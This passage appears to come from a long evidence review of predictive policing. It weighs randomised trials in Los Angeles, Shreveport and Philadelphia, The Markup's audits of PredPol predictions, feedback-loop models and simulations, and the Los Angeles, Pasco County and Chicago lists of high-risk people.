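The same bias should affect analyst days, when the apparent reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two reductions was not significant either, at about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes with a standard error of nearly 0.7. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, nevertheless reports that the difference was significant.

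Comparing crime on algorithm days and analyst days avoids the problem with patrol time. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The published totals for Southwest leave out some analyst shifts, so they are not comparable. These figures give little sign that the algorithm's map was better, but they do not rule it out. Even if the algorithm prevented twice as much crime as the analysts, the difference would be only about 0.3 crimes a day, and a trial of this length would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting it.

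### Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a forecasting model they had built. It estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each block-sized cell over the next month, using past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season. According to RAND, which evaluated the experiment, three districts sent officers on overtime to the cells with the highest forecasts. Three matched districts also sent officers on overtime, but to places where crimes had already clustered. This is a good test of what forecasting adds to ordinary hot-spot policing.

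RAND found no significant difference in crime. This is unsurprising with only three pairs of districts, because even if forecasting made no difference, the forecasting district would have less crime in all three pairs one time in eight. The police also did not follow the plan. They never held the monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours they devoted to the programme fell by more than 60% over the trial.

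During the first four months, two of the forecasting districts had 35% less property crime per month than their control districts, a significant difference. One command ran both districts. It put in far more hours than the third district and assigned a sergeant to supervise the patrols, so extra effort may explain the reduction better than the forecasts do. Picking out two districts and four months also makes a chance result more likely. Officers in these districts stopped people in the flagged cells for breaking local ordinances or looking suspicious, then checked their records. A false positive about a place could therefore lead police to stop someone who happened to be there.

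*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) was a larger trial that randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. It used a different program, HunchLab, which could draw on household income, rents and vacant housing as well as past crime. Each day the program chose three boxes per district, each about the size of a city block. In one group, officers heard about the boxes at roll call. In the second group, a marked car also patrolled the boxes for an eight-hour shift, and in the third, an unmarked car did so. The control districts policed as usual, without the software.

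In the three-month property crime phase, the marked-car districts had an estimated 31% less crime in and around the boxes than the control districts, but the plausible range ran from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. Neither telling officers about the boxes nor sending unmarked cars made a clear difference. In the violent crime phase, estimated crime was slightly to substantially higher under all three approaches than in the control districts, but there were too few crimes to draw any conclusion.

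The forecasts were often wrong because no crime occurred. A control district had no property crime in about 40% of shifts and no violent crime in about 70%, so all three boxes were false positives on those shifts. The trial made this worse by requiring three boxes in every district, even the quietest. The software also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

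Even if the 31% reduction is real, it is small in absolute terms. The five control districts had 68 property crimes in and around their boxes during the whole phase. A 31% reduction from that number would be about 21 fewer crimes for some 450 car shifts, or one for every 21 shifts. The reduction also would not prove that the software was useful, because the marked-car districts had both a forecast and a dedicated car. A car sent to places that local officers already knew about might have done as well.

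### Who was arrested in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm changed the ethnic mix of arrests. They found that the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests per division were also about the same on both kinds of day.

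Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days. The table shows totals for the three divisions, with North Hollywood's figures adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

| Arrests inside the boxes | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

Although the proportions were similar, there were 100 more arrests of Black people in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts', and 12 more of white people. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third. The higher crime is a reasonable explanation for the increase in arrests, but people living in the algorithm's boxes still saw more arrests around them.

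The test of proportions was also imprecise. In Southwest, where most arrests inside boxes took place, Black people accounted for 70% of these arrests on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

Los Angeles officers have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, of which only 1.6% are arrests. The study has no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest, though Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that these rose while arrests stayed the same.

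An algorithm could pass the comparison with analysts and still be unfair. If police already arrested Black people unfairly often when they used the analysts' maps, an algorithm that kept the racial proportions of arrests the same would preserve that unfairness. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* instead compares PredPol boxes that police received with similar boxes that they did not, which is better suited to measuring how sending officers to a box affects the people there.

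The result also depends on the algorithm's data, which were reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, mostly made by victims. Brantingham and colleagues warn that there may be reason for pessimism if police use arrests or offences that officers have more discretion to pursue. Patrols could then create a feedback loop by producing the records that send them back to the same places. Audits and simulations of PredPol have examined this risk more directly.

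### Comparing the school and police trials

The Virginia trial produced a clear result with only 201 students because nearly half of those in the control schools received long suspensions, which left plenty of room for improvement, and staff could reduce suspensions by changing their own decisions. Police have no such direct control over burglary, and the patrol trials had to detect modest effects on small numbers of crimes.

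The trials also compared these programmes with different alternatives. In Virginia, the alternative to threat assessment was zero tolerance, so part of the trained schools' advantage reflects how harsh that policy was. A school that has already stopped suspending students automatically should benefit less. In Los Angeles and Shreveport, the alternative to forecasting software was analysts and maps that already directed officers to likely places, so the software could add less.

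People with a stake in the methods ran the trials that reported clear benefits. Cornell and Maeng (2020), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy*, disclose that Cornell is the main developer of the guidelines. Of the seven people who wrote the Los Angeles and Kent study, five held stock in PredPol and the other two worked for the police forces involved. Two of the stockholders, Brantingham and Mohler, had co-founded the company, and Brantingham and colleagues disclose that both were also directors when they published the arrest study. Ratcliffe and colleagues had no financial interest in HunchLab, and neither their trial nor RAND's found a significant benefit.

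This pattern calls for caution but does not prove bias, because the Shreveport and Philadelphia trials could have missed a real effect. Cornell's involvement is unlikely to explain the whole Virginia result, given the random assignment and the size of the difference, though an independent repeat would make the result more convincing. The Los Angeles result deserves less confidence because it depends on an analysis that random assignment does not protect from confounding. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a database of policing research, rates that trial "Very Rigorous" and the programme "Effective". The rigour rating suits the trial's design better than the analysis behind the 7.4% figure. For Shreveport, CEBCP records no evidence of an effect.

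Even the Virginia result does not depend on the teams' skill at judging threats. If they had graded students at random but still replaced most suspensions with counselling, the outcomes could have been much the same. A school division might get much of the benefit just by ending automatic suspension.

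## Place-based crime prediction: audits and simulations

Companies did not release the predictions they sold to police forces, so few outsiders could check them. Then the technology site Gizmodo found millions of PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, worked with Gizmodo to map the predicted locations. Two years later, The Markup checked whether one city's predictions had come true. Academic researchers have used simulations to study what happens when a program keeps updating on records from the patrols it directs, which neither audit could show.

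### Accuracy in Plainfield

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examines the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Of the 38 police forces in the original investigation, only Plainfield's supplied enough data on when officers had visited the predicted places. Officers had visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes. The Markup excluded these, because a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime, and tested the other 23,631.

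There were 80 predictions a day from 25 February to 18 December 2018. Each covered one type of crime, a police shift of just over 11 hours and a box about 500 feet square. The Markup counted a match when someone reported a crime of that type, during that shift, inside a larger 600-foot box, to allow for imprecise addresses.

| Predicted crime | Predictions | Predictions that matched | Crimes reported | Crimes matched |
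|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 336 | 34 |

The positive predictive value was therefore under 0.5%, and the sensitivity was 10%. Some apparent false positives may have correctly predicted crimes that nobody reported. But even if victims reported only 40% of crimes, close to the national rate for violent crime, about 99% of the predictions would still have been wrong. When The Markup counted any reported crime as a match, including fraud and marijuana possession, 18% of predictions matched.

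Most of the predictions had to be wrong, because the software made 80 a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day. A low hit rate is therefore compatible with real skill. The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", and a rough calculation shows how much better. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 of The Markup's boxes. At any moment, about nine of them had a prediction of robbery or assault. Nine boxes placed at random would have matched about 3 of the 139 robberies and assaults, and the software matched 20. For burglary, random placement would have matched about 4 of the 116, and the software matched 8. Chance alone would produce at least that many burglary matches about one time in twenty.

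The software clearly did better than chance on robbery and assault, though perhaps not on burglary. But random selection is a poor standard because crime is so concentrated. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Any officer who knows the busiest blocks would also do better than chance. A fairer test would use the previous year's crime counts to choose the same number of boxes for each shift, then compare how many crimes each method matched in places that no officer visited. If the simple count did as well, the software would have added nothing. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's.

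"I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," police captain David Guarino said of Geolitica's software in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The force had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second. Geolitica did not respond to the findings and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers and took over its customers, said it had not bought the code that made the predictions.

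On Geolitica's website, a Plainfield sergeant gave a more favourable account, describing a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot. The story may well be true, but a program that makes more than 23,000 predictions will produce a few dozen such stories in ten months, and testimonials leave out the predicted locations where no crime occurred.

### Where the predictions fell

Critics of predictive policing often merge three claims about bias: that predictions fall more heavily on some groups, that they are less accurate for those groups, and that police treat people unequally when acting on them. One claim can be true without the others. For example, accurate predictions would still fall more heavily on some groups if crime did. Even inaccurate predictions would do little harm in a city like Plainfield, where officers ignored them.

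The strongest evidence is that predictions fall unequally. The 2021 analysis covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. The Markup ranked each jurisdiction's block groups (census areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people) by number of predictions, then compared the residents of the top 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction.

| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas |
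|---|---|
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 of 38 |
| Black residents | 25 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 |
| Asian residents | 13 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 of 38 |

If the predictions were unrelated to race or income, a group's share would be higher in the most-targeted areas in very roughly half the jurisdictions. The Latino figure is therefore weak evidence by itself, while the figures for white residents and for rich and poor households are much stronger. Within a typical jurisdiction, an area's predictions correlated modestly with the makeup of its population. The median correlation was 0.16 for the Black share of residents, −0.26 for the white share and 0.27 for low-income households.

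These correlations may understate the pattern, because a block group is far larger than a prediction box. In one mostly white block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. The Markup checked 135 block groups whose populations had been fairly stable since the 2010 census, and in 89 of them the most-targeted block had a higher Black or Latino share than the typical block.

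Some jurisdictions did not follow the trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas, and in Piscataway, New Jersey, many were for drunk driving and other traffic offences on main roads.

The extremes were very large. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports 2,900 predictions over 29 months for a low-income housing complex in Elgin, compared with 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. At a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an assault about five times a day for 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. (Many assaults end without an arrest, and PredPol said the city had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions.)

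PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software used no data on race and that some areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. This may be largely right, but the data are still not neutral, because reporting rates differ by race and income. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, white victims of violent crime are less likely than Black or Latino victims to tell the police. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less.

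A difference of 12% can matter because the software lists only the highest-ranked boxes. The map can show one street every day and never show another with almost as many recorded burglaries.

The company's founders knew about the disparity. In a 2018 study led by one of them, researchers calculated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They also devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but predicted later crime reports less well. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. His objection has some merit if patrols prevent crime, which the trials have not clearly shown, and if recorded crime reasonably reflects where the victims are.

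### How a feedback loop works

Recorded crime can become a worse guide to where crime happens once police use it to decide where to patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a model of two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one officer. Each day the officer visits one neighbourhood, chosen at random with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and adds any crime discovered there to the record. The model initially assumes that nobody else reports crime.

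Suppose the neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to either. Past policing has left 60 incidents on record for A and 40 for B. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer goes to A about 600 times and finds 60 incidents, and goes to B about 400 times and finds 40. The totals are now 120 and 80, so A still has 60% of the recorded incidents, and the new data seem to confirm that it has more crime. More years of the same patrols would not correct the mistake, because the officer finds crime in proportion to the time spent looking.

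The error grows when the neighbourhoods' crime rates actually differ. Suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Patrols in this model are meant to be proportional to crime, so B should get 52% of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets almost all of them.

This can take a very long time, however. If each neighbourhood started with 100 incidents on record, B would not reach two-thirds of the patrols until the officer had found about 300,000 crimes. A larger difference in crime between the neighbourhoods or a stricter rule for choosing where to go would speed this up. If the officer always went to the neighbourhood with more incidents on record, the first to take the lead would keep it permanently, because the officer would never record crimes in the other. PredPol's rule is closer to this one, since it ranks the boxes and marks the top ones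 on the map.

Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop because people can call the police from a place that no officer is visiting. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run split of patrols when the record includes both incidents the public reports and incidents officers discover. The table applies the formula to two neighbourhoods, A and B, with crime rates of 10% and 20%, where B should get two-thirds of the patrols.

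| Weight given to incidents that officers find | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None, only public reports | 67% |
| Half | 73% |
| Nine-tenths | 91% |
| All | 100% |

The risk of a feedback loop depends heavily on the type of crime. Victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, so those records should produce only a mild loop. Police find most drug offences themselves, so drug records should produce a stronger one.

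Ensign and colleagues propose changing only the data that go into the software. Their method discards some of the incidents that officers find, with a larger share discarded in places they visit often. In the example with equal crime, an incident found in A would enter the record with a probability of 40%, B's share of the patrols, and an incident found in B with a probability of 60%. The record would therefore gain 24 of A's 60 new incidents and 24 of B's 40, and would gradually move towards the correct even split.

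To apply this remedy, a police force has to know which incidents its officers found and which the public reported. Plainfield's crime reports did not distinguish the two.

### Simulations of biased records

A simulation can test whether predictions are less accurate for some groups, which the audits could not do. The Markup compared Plainfield's predictions with reported crime, so a street where victims don't report crimes would look safe in both. In a simulation, researchers decide where crimes happen, so they can compare the predictions with all crimes, including unreported ones. The reliability of the results depends on how realistic the researchers' assumptions about crime are.

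In the best-known example, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug-crime records from Oakland, California, through PredPol's published algorithm. Lum summarises the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016). For comparison, they built a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health surveys, which show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulation added the drug crimes found by these patrols to the data, the algorithm kept sending officers back to the same places, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

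This is good evidence that the software would have reproduced the geographic pattern of past drug enforcement. It is weaker evidence that the predictions would have been wrong, because the survey measures drug use, while police records also cover dealing, which may be concentrated in different places. PredPol told its customers not to predict drug offences, saying that officers have too much discretion over them, but The Markup found four jurisdictions that did so anyway. One of them, Piscataway, received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions, and its police chief did not recall any instruction against them.

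PredPol usually defended itself by saying that it relied on reports from victims. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested that defence with a simulation of Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They generated artificial crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, then deleted some according to how often victims in that district go to the police. Two forecasting models, one of them a self-exciting process like PredPol's, predicted too few hot spots in the districts where people report less, whatever the real level of crime.

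Suppose one district has 120 robberies and victims report half of them, so the police record 60. Another district has 100 robberies, but victims report 80% of them, so the police record 80. The second district gets the patrols, although it has less crime. This happens without any biased officers or a feedback loop. The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose would not help, because the missing crimes were never reported to the police.

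Crime prediction software can disadvantage different groups depending on who underreports crime. The American figures suggest that software would underestimate crime in white and wealthy areas. By contrast, *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where middle-class residents were more likely to report crimes and to have the police accept their complaints, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report. Software that underestimated crime in those communities would leave them with too little protection.

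Nobody can correct for this precisely, because the reporting rate is the share of crimes that are recorded, and nobody knows how many crimes happened. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a method for finding areas whose reporting profiles differ from those of otherwise similar areas, but warns that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime. Auditors can use the difference to decide which records to examine more closely.

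### Predictive and hot-spot policing in Baltimore

The Oakland and Bogotá studies show that predictions can be biased, but police who stop using the software still have to decide where to patrol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with the usual alternative, hot-spot maps. One map used the past month's crimes and another used at least a year's.

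The researchers used real crime records from Baltimore and simulated 300 days of patrols, starting on 1 January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood where the program sent them. The detected crimes then went into the data for the next day's predictions. The researchers ran eight versions of the simulation, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

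PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight versions. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five versions when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. The hot-spot maps were also subject to feedback loops, but PredPol's results tended to get worse faster.

| What worsened over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
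|---|---|---|---|
| Equality across all neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 versions | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight versions. PredPol's better averages may therefore depend on when the researchers stopped. A city that plans to use a system for five years should care more about the trend than about the average for the first ten months.

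The direction of the drift also differed from Oakland's. When the simulation used all crime records, police moved mostly towards white neighbourhoods, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most versions. A neighbourhood was over-policed if its share of police exceeded its share of crime, and eight of the ten that PredPol most often over-policed were white. When the simulation used only aggravated assaults, police moved towards Black neighbourhoods, and nine of the ten most often over-policed across the three methods were Black. The same algorithm in the same city can therefore shift police towards either group's neighbourhoods, depending on which crimes the police choose to predict.

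Some of the racial gaps narrowed only because patrols that started in neighbourhoods of one race were moving towards neighbourhoods of the other. Semsar and colleagues point out that these gaps could reopen in the opposite direction if the simulation ran longer.

The simulation's main weakness is that it treats Baltimore's crime records as complete and accurate. If police had recorded more minor offences in Black neighbourhoods because they patrolled there more, the simulation would count extra patrols there as proportionate. It also assumes that patrols never deter anyone and that people report crime at the same rate everywhere, which removes the bias that Akpinar and colleagues studied. The comparison between the three methods is more reliable than any single figure because all three used the same flawed records.

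### What police did with the predictions

There is much less evidence that the predictions made police treat people unequally. The Markup filed more than 100 records requests, and 11 forces supplied arrest data. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. None of the 38 forces could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. These findings are consistent with the Los Angeles trial, which found no significant change in the racial mix of arrests.

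One reason may be that officers often paid little attention to the maps. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission examined logs of officers' visits to predicted places and found that most visits lasted less than a minute, though some lasted more than an hour. In other cities, officers drove to the predicted places and did their paperwork there.

In all 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest data, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction. They also had more use of force in three of the five jurisdictions that supplied data on it. The Markup attributes this to the software largely recommending places where officers already went. Policing was unequal in some of these cities. In Salisbury, Maryland, police stopped Black people at twice the rate of white people and were almost three times as likely to search them during a stop. But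 those figures include every stop, and nothing links them to the predictions.

Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. In February 2019, Los Angeles police stopped Corey Moses for smoking in a non-smoking area, at a place and time covered by a prediction. They found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine and jailed him for the night. Nobody can tell whether the software led to the stop. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers says its members are not told when prediction software leads to charges. To settle the question, a police force would have to record which officers went to an area because of a prediction, and whom they stopped, searched and arrested there.

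A false positive about a place can do considerable harm, but only if someone acts on it. The Markup cites a study that found extra policing of New York hot spots lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. The criminologist David Weisburd, who reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that sending police to places where no crime occurs is destructive in itself, because bad things can happen wherever police go.

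For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues asked 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics in Britain to assess such tools in small mixed groups. Most participants already worked on racial bias in policing, so they do not represent the public or the police as a whole. All three groups that rated hot-spot prediction called it a medium risk, to be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated software that predicts what a named person will do said police should not use it.

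## Police lists of high-risk people checked against outcomes

Since at least 2011, American police forces have kept lists of people they expect to commit or suffer violence, and auditors, researchers and courts have examined some of the results. To build a list, a force chooses whose records to search, which facts to count and how much weight to give each. It then sets a threshold, either a minimum score or a fixed number of names, and tells officers what to do about the people listed. Some lists include likely victims, so a false positive can be a person wrongly expected either to shoot someone or to be shot.

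### Points and quotas in Los Angeles

Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme, used a simple score. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) says the programme began in one police area in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 by 2018. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent repeat offenders as the tumours. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning people, picked out anyone linked to violence or guns, and added up each person's points.

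| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 |
| Any violent crime on record | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 |

A man on probation whom police records describe as a gang member would have 16 points after six quality contacts, even with no history of violence or handgun arrests. A man with an arrest for robbery at gunpoint, no gang label and one quality contact would have 11. Staff said a quality contact was one connected with a gun incident, but no document defined the term. Officers were also told to seek out people on the list, and each new contact could add a point, which created a risk of a feedback loop. In 2017 the department put more weight on serious conduct by giving five points for every recent violent arrest and every recent gun incident.

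Police listed the 12 people with the most points in each area, regardless of how many dangerous people lived there. Officers saw the listed people's photographs and addresses in bulletins. They could send a listed person a letter, check for warrants or knock on the door.

In practice, many areas ignored the score. Of the eight areas the inspector general's staff visited, five accepted informal suggestions from officers and two did not use points at all. The database held 637 people, 112 of whom had zero points. Among the 255 with a detailed breakdown, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for violence and about half had none involving a gun. These people may still have been dangerous, but there is little reason in their records to think they were among the 12 most dangerous people in their area.

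Of the people on the active list, 53% were Latino, 31% were Black and 15% were white. The makeup of people arrested for serious violence was similar, at 49%, 34% and 12%. This suggests that the list added little racial disparity beyond any in the arrests. The comparison cannot show whether the arrests were biased, or whether the list was wrong more often about one group.

The consequences for most people seem to have been limited. Nearly 30% of the people in the database had no activity recorded against them, and officers who went to check on someone failed to find them about 70% of the time. The inspector general's staff could link only one complaint and one use of force to the programme. But for about half of the recorded activity, including most of the arrests, they could not tell whether it had happened because of the list.

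Nobody published a count of how many listed people later committed violence. The programme's research partner reported that homicides in Newton, the first area to use LASER, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. This comparison covers only one area and one year of the programme, and LASER also sent extra patrols to hot spots there. The police suspended the list in August 2018. In April 2019, after the review, the police chief planned to scrap it, according to Police Magazine (2019).

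### Two lists in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, ran two lists. The older one, begun in 2011, led to a lawsuit. *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy* (Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn, 2022), written for the National Policing Institute, examines the newer one, which the US Justice Department paid for. Any favourable finding about the newer list is therefore not evidence in favour of the older one.

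To qualify for the older list, a person of any age needed at least two arrests for burglary, theft or violent crime. Analysts then ranked people by the number and severity of their offences, gang affiliation and the time since their last arrest. The score covered three years and included suspicions as well as arrests. The Tampa Bay Times reported that one in ten people on the list were under 18, but the sheriff's office disputed this.

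The office also kept a separate category of "at risk" students. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*, one D in a semester or three or four absences in a quarter was enough to flag a student. Being the victim of a personal crime was another risk factor. Many harmless children get a D or miss three days of school, so using these criteria to find future criminals is bound to produce mostly false positives. Counting victimisation also means that a child could attract police suspicion by reporting an assault.

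#### What the newer list did

The newer programme excluded children and drew on scoring systems from Tampa and Los Angeles. For its list of violent offenders, a person received five points each for a recent gun offence, recent violence, gang membership, recent probation or release from prison, and being a suspect in a shooting. Being an associate of a suspect added three points. Being a shooting victim added one point, as did each quality contact with police. To be listed, a person needed 15 points and at least two arrests in three years. A second list covered drug offenders and added a point for an overdose.

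The two lists covered 101 people. On average, each had 0.076 arrests or stops a month while listed, compared with 0.154 at other times. About three-quarters had none while listed. Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn suggest that the programme may have deterred crime, but they did not subtract time people spent in jail, when deputies could not stop them. People were also put on the lists after a run of arrests, and a quieter period would often have followed anyway. Once the analysis allowed for a general decline over time, the difference between listed and unlisted months was no longer statistically significant.

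The figures suggest that deputies did not use this list to justify constant stops, but the assessment did not test whether the score identified people who would otherwise have committed violence. Black people made up 15% of those listed and 8.5% of the county's Black and white residents, but the list included only 15 Black people, so a few names more or less would change the comparison. Race made no detectable difference to how often deputies stopped or arrested people on the list.

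#### The lawsuit over the older list

Four residents sued the sheriff in March 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. Some were on the older list and others were parents of people on it. They said deputies came to their homes repeatedly, threatened them with arrest if they refused a search, and arrested family members for minor violations.

According to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented the residents, deputies looked for reasons to fine the families, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. In one recording, a deputy told a woman that she was getting citations because her son was on the list. One deputy wrote in an email that the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison", and another boasted of helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses.

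The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial, and agreed never to revive the programme. He admitted that the visits had gone beyond a police officer's ordinary right to knock on a door, had interfered with family relationships and had violated due process. The settlement was $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The office had already told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list. After the settlement, the office said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe", according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

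The case did not establish racial discrimination or show how accurate the list was. The court had dismissed the residents' equal protection claim in 2022 because people on the list were not a group that the law specially protects. Even a correct prediction about a son would not have justified fining his mother over her lawn. Outsiders also had trouble checking the programme. Southern Legal Counsel, which sued for the programme's records, reports that a Florida appeals court found the sheriff's office had broken the law by withholding them.

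### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's list used a statistical model instead of hand-picked points. Its 2013 pilot listed the 426 people with the highest estimated risk of being involved in gun violence, and the police gave their names to district commanders. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND by matching people on the list with similar people who were not on it and comparing the outcomes of the two groups.

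Three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over the following year had been on the list, a sensitivity of 0.7% for homicide. The positive predictive value was also about 0.7%, since 423 of the 426 people listed were not murdered. Their risk was still far above the average resident's, although three deaths are too few to estimate it precisely. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, and the pilot had no detectable effect on citywide homicides.

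However, people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have identified shooters whom the matching had missed, but Saunders and her colleagues suggest that officers used it as a source of suspects. If so, being on the list raised a person's chance of arrest without any change in behaviour, and an arrest caused by the list would look like a successful prediction. Commanders also received little guidance on what to do with the names, so the study is a weak test of whether well-designed help would have prevented shootings.

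#### From hundreds of names to hundreds of thousands

By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version of the model, the police were using the fifth, and neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the fifth version and its successor. Both versions estimated the chance that a person would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. They used the person's age at the latest arrest, past shootings and assaults in which the person was a victim, arrests for violence and weapons, and the trend in the person's involvement in crime. The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation.

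Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. Gunshot victims with no arrests did not receive one because the police had no identification number for them. The ACLU of Illinois objected that the people in the databases were disproportionately people of colour. The inspector general's office noted that the demographic makeup of the databases matched that of arrests in the city. This explains the disparity but does not justify it if the arrests were unfair.

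Having a score therefore meant little more than having been arrested, but some officers thought it meant much more. According to police data, 16% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but one commander estimated 95%, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were. From 2015, officers recorded scores in arrest reports, and daily emails to the mayor's office sometimes included whether a person involved in a shooting had one.

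The police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person who had stayed out of trouble kept the old score and someone newly arrested had none. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's death. Others showed more weapons incidents in the last four years than in the last ten, which is impossible.

Arrests counted towards the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. This mattered because the police used scores for enforcement as well as help. A high score could lead to a visit offering social services, but anyone visited could also face harsher charges if arrested later. Commanders could use the score when choosing people for a programme of tougher prosecution. The model did not distinguish likely shooters from likely victims, so a person could come under closer police attention because he was likely to be shot.

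The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

### Predicting who will be shot

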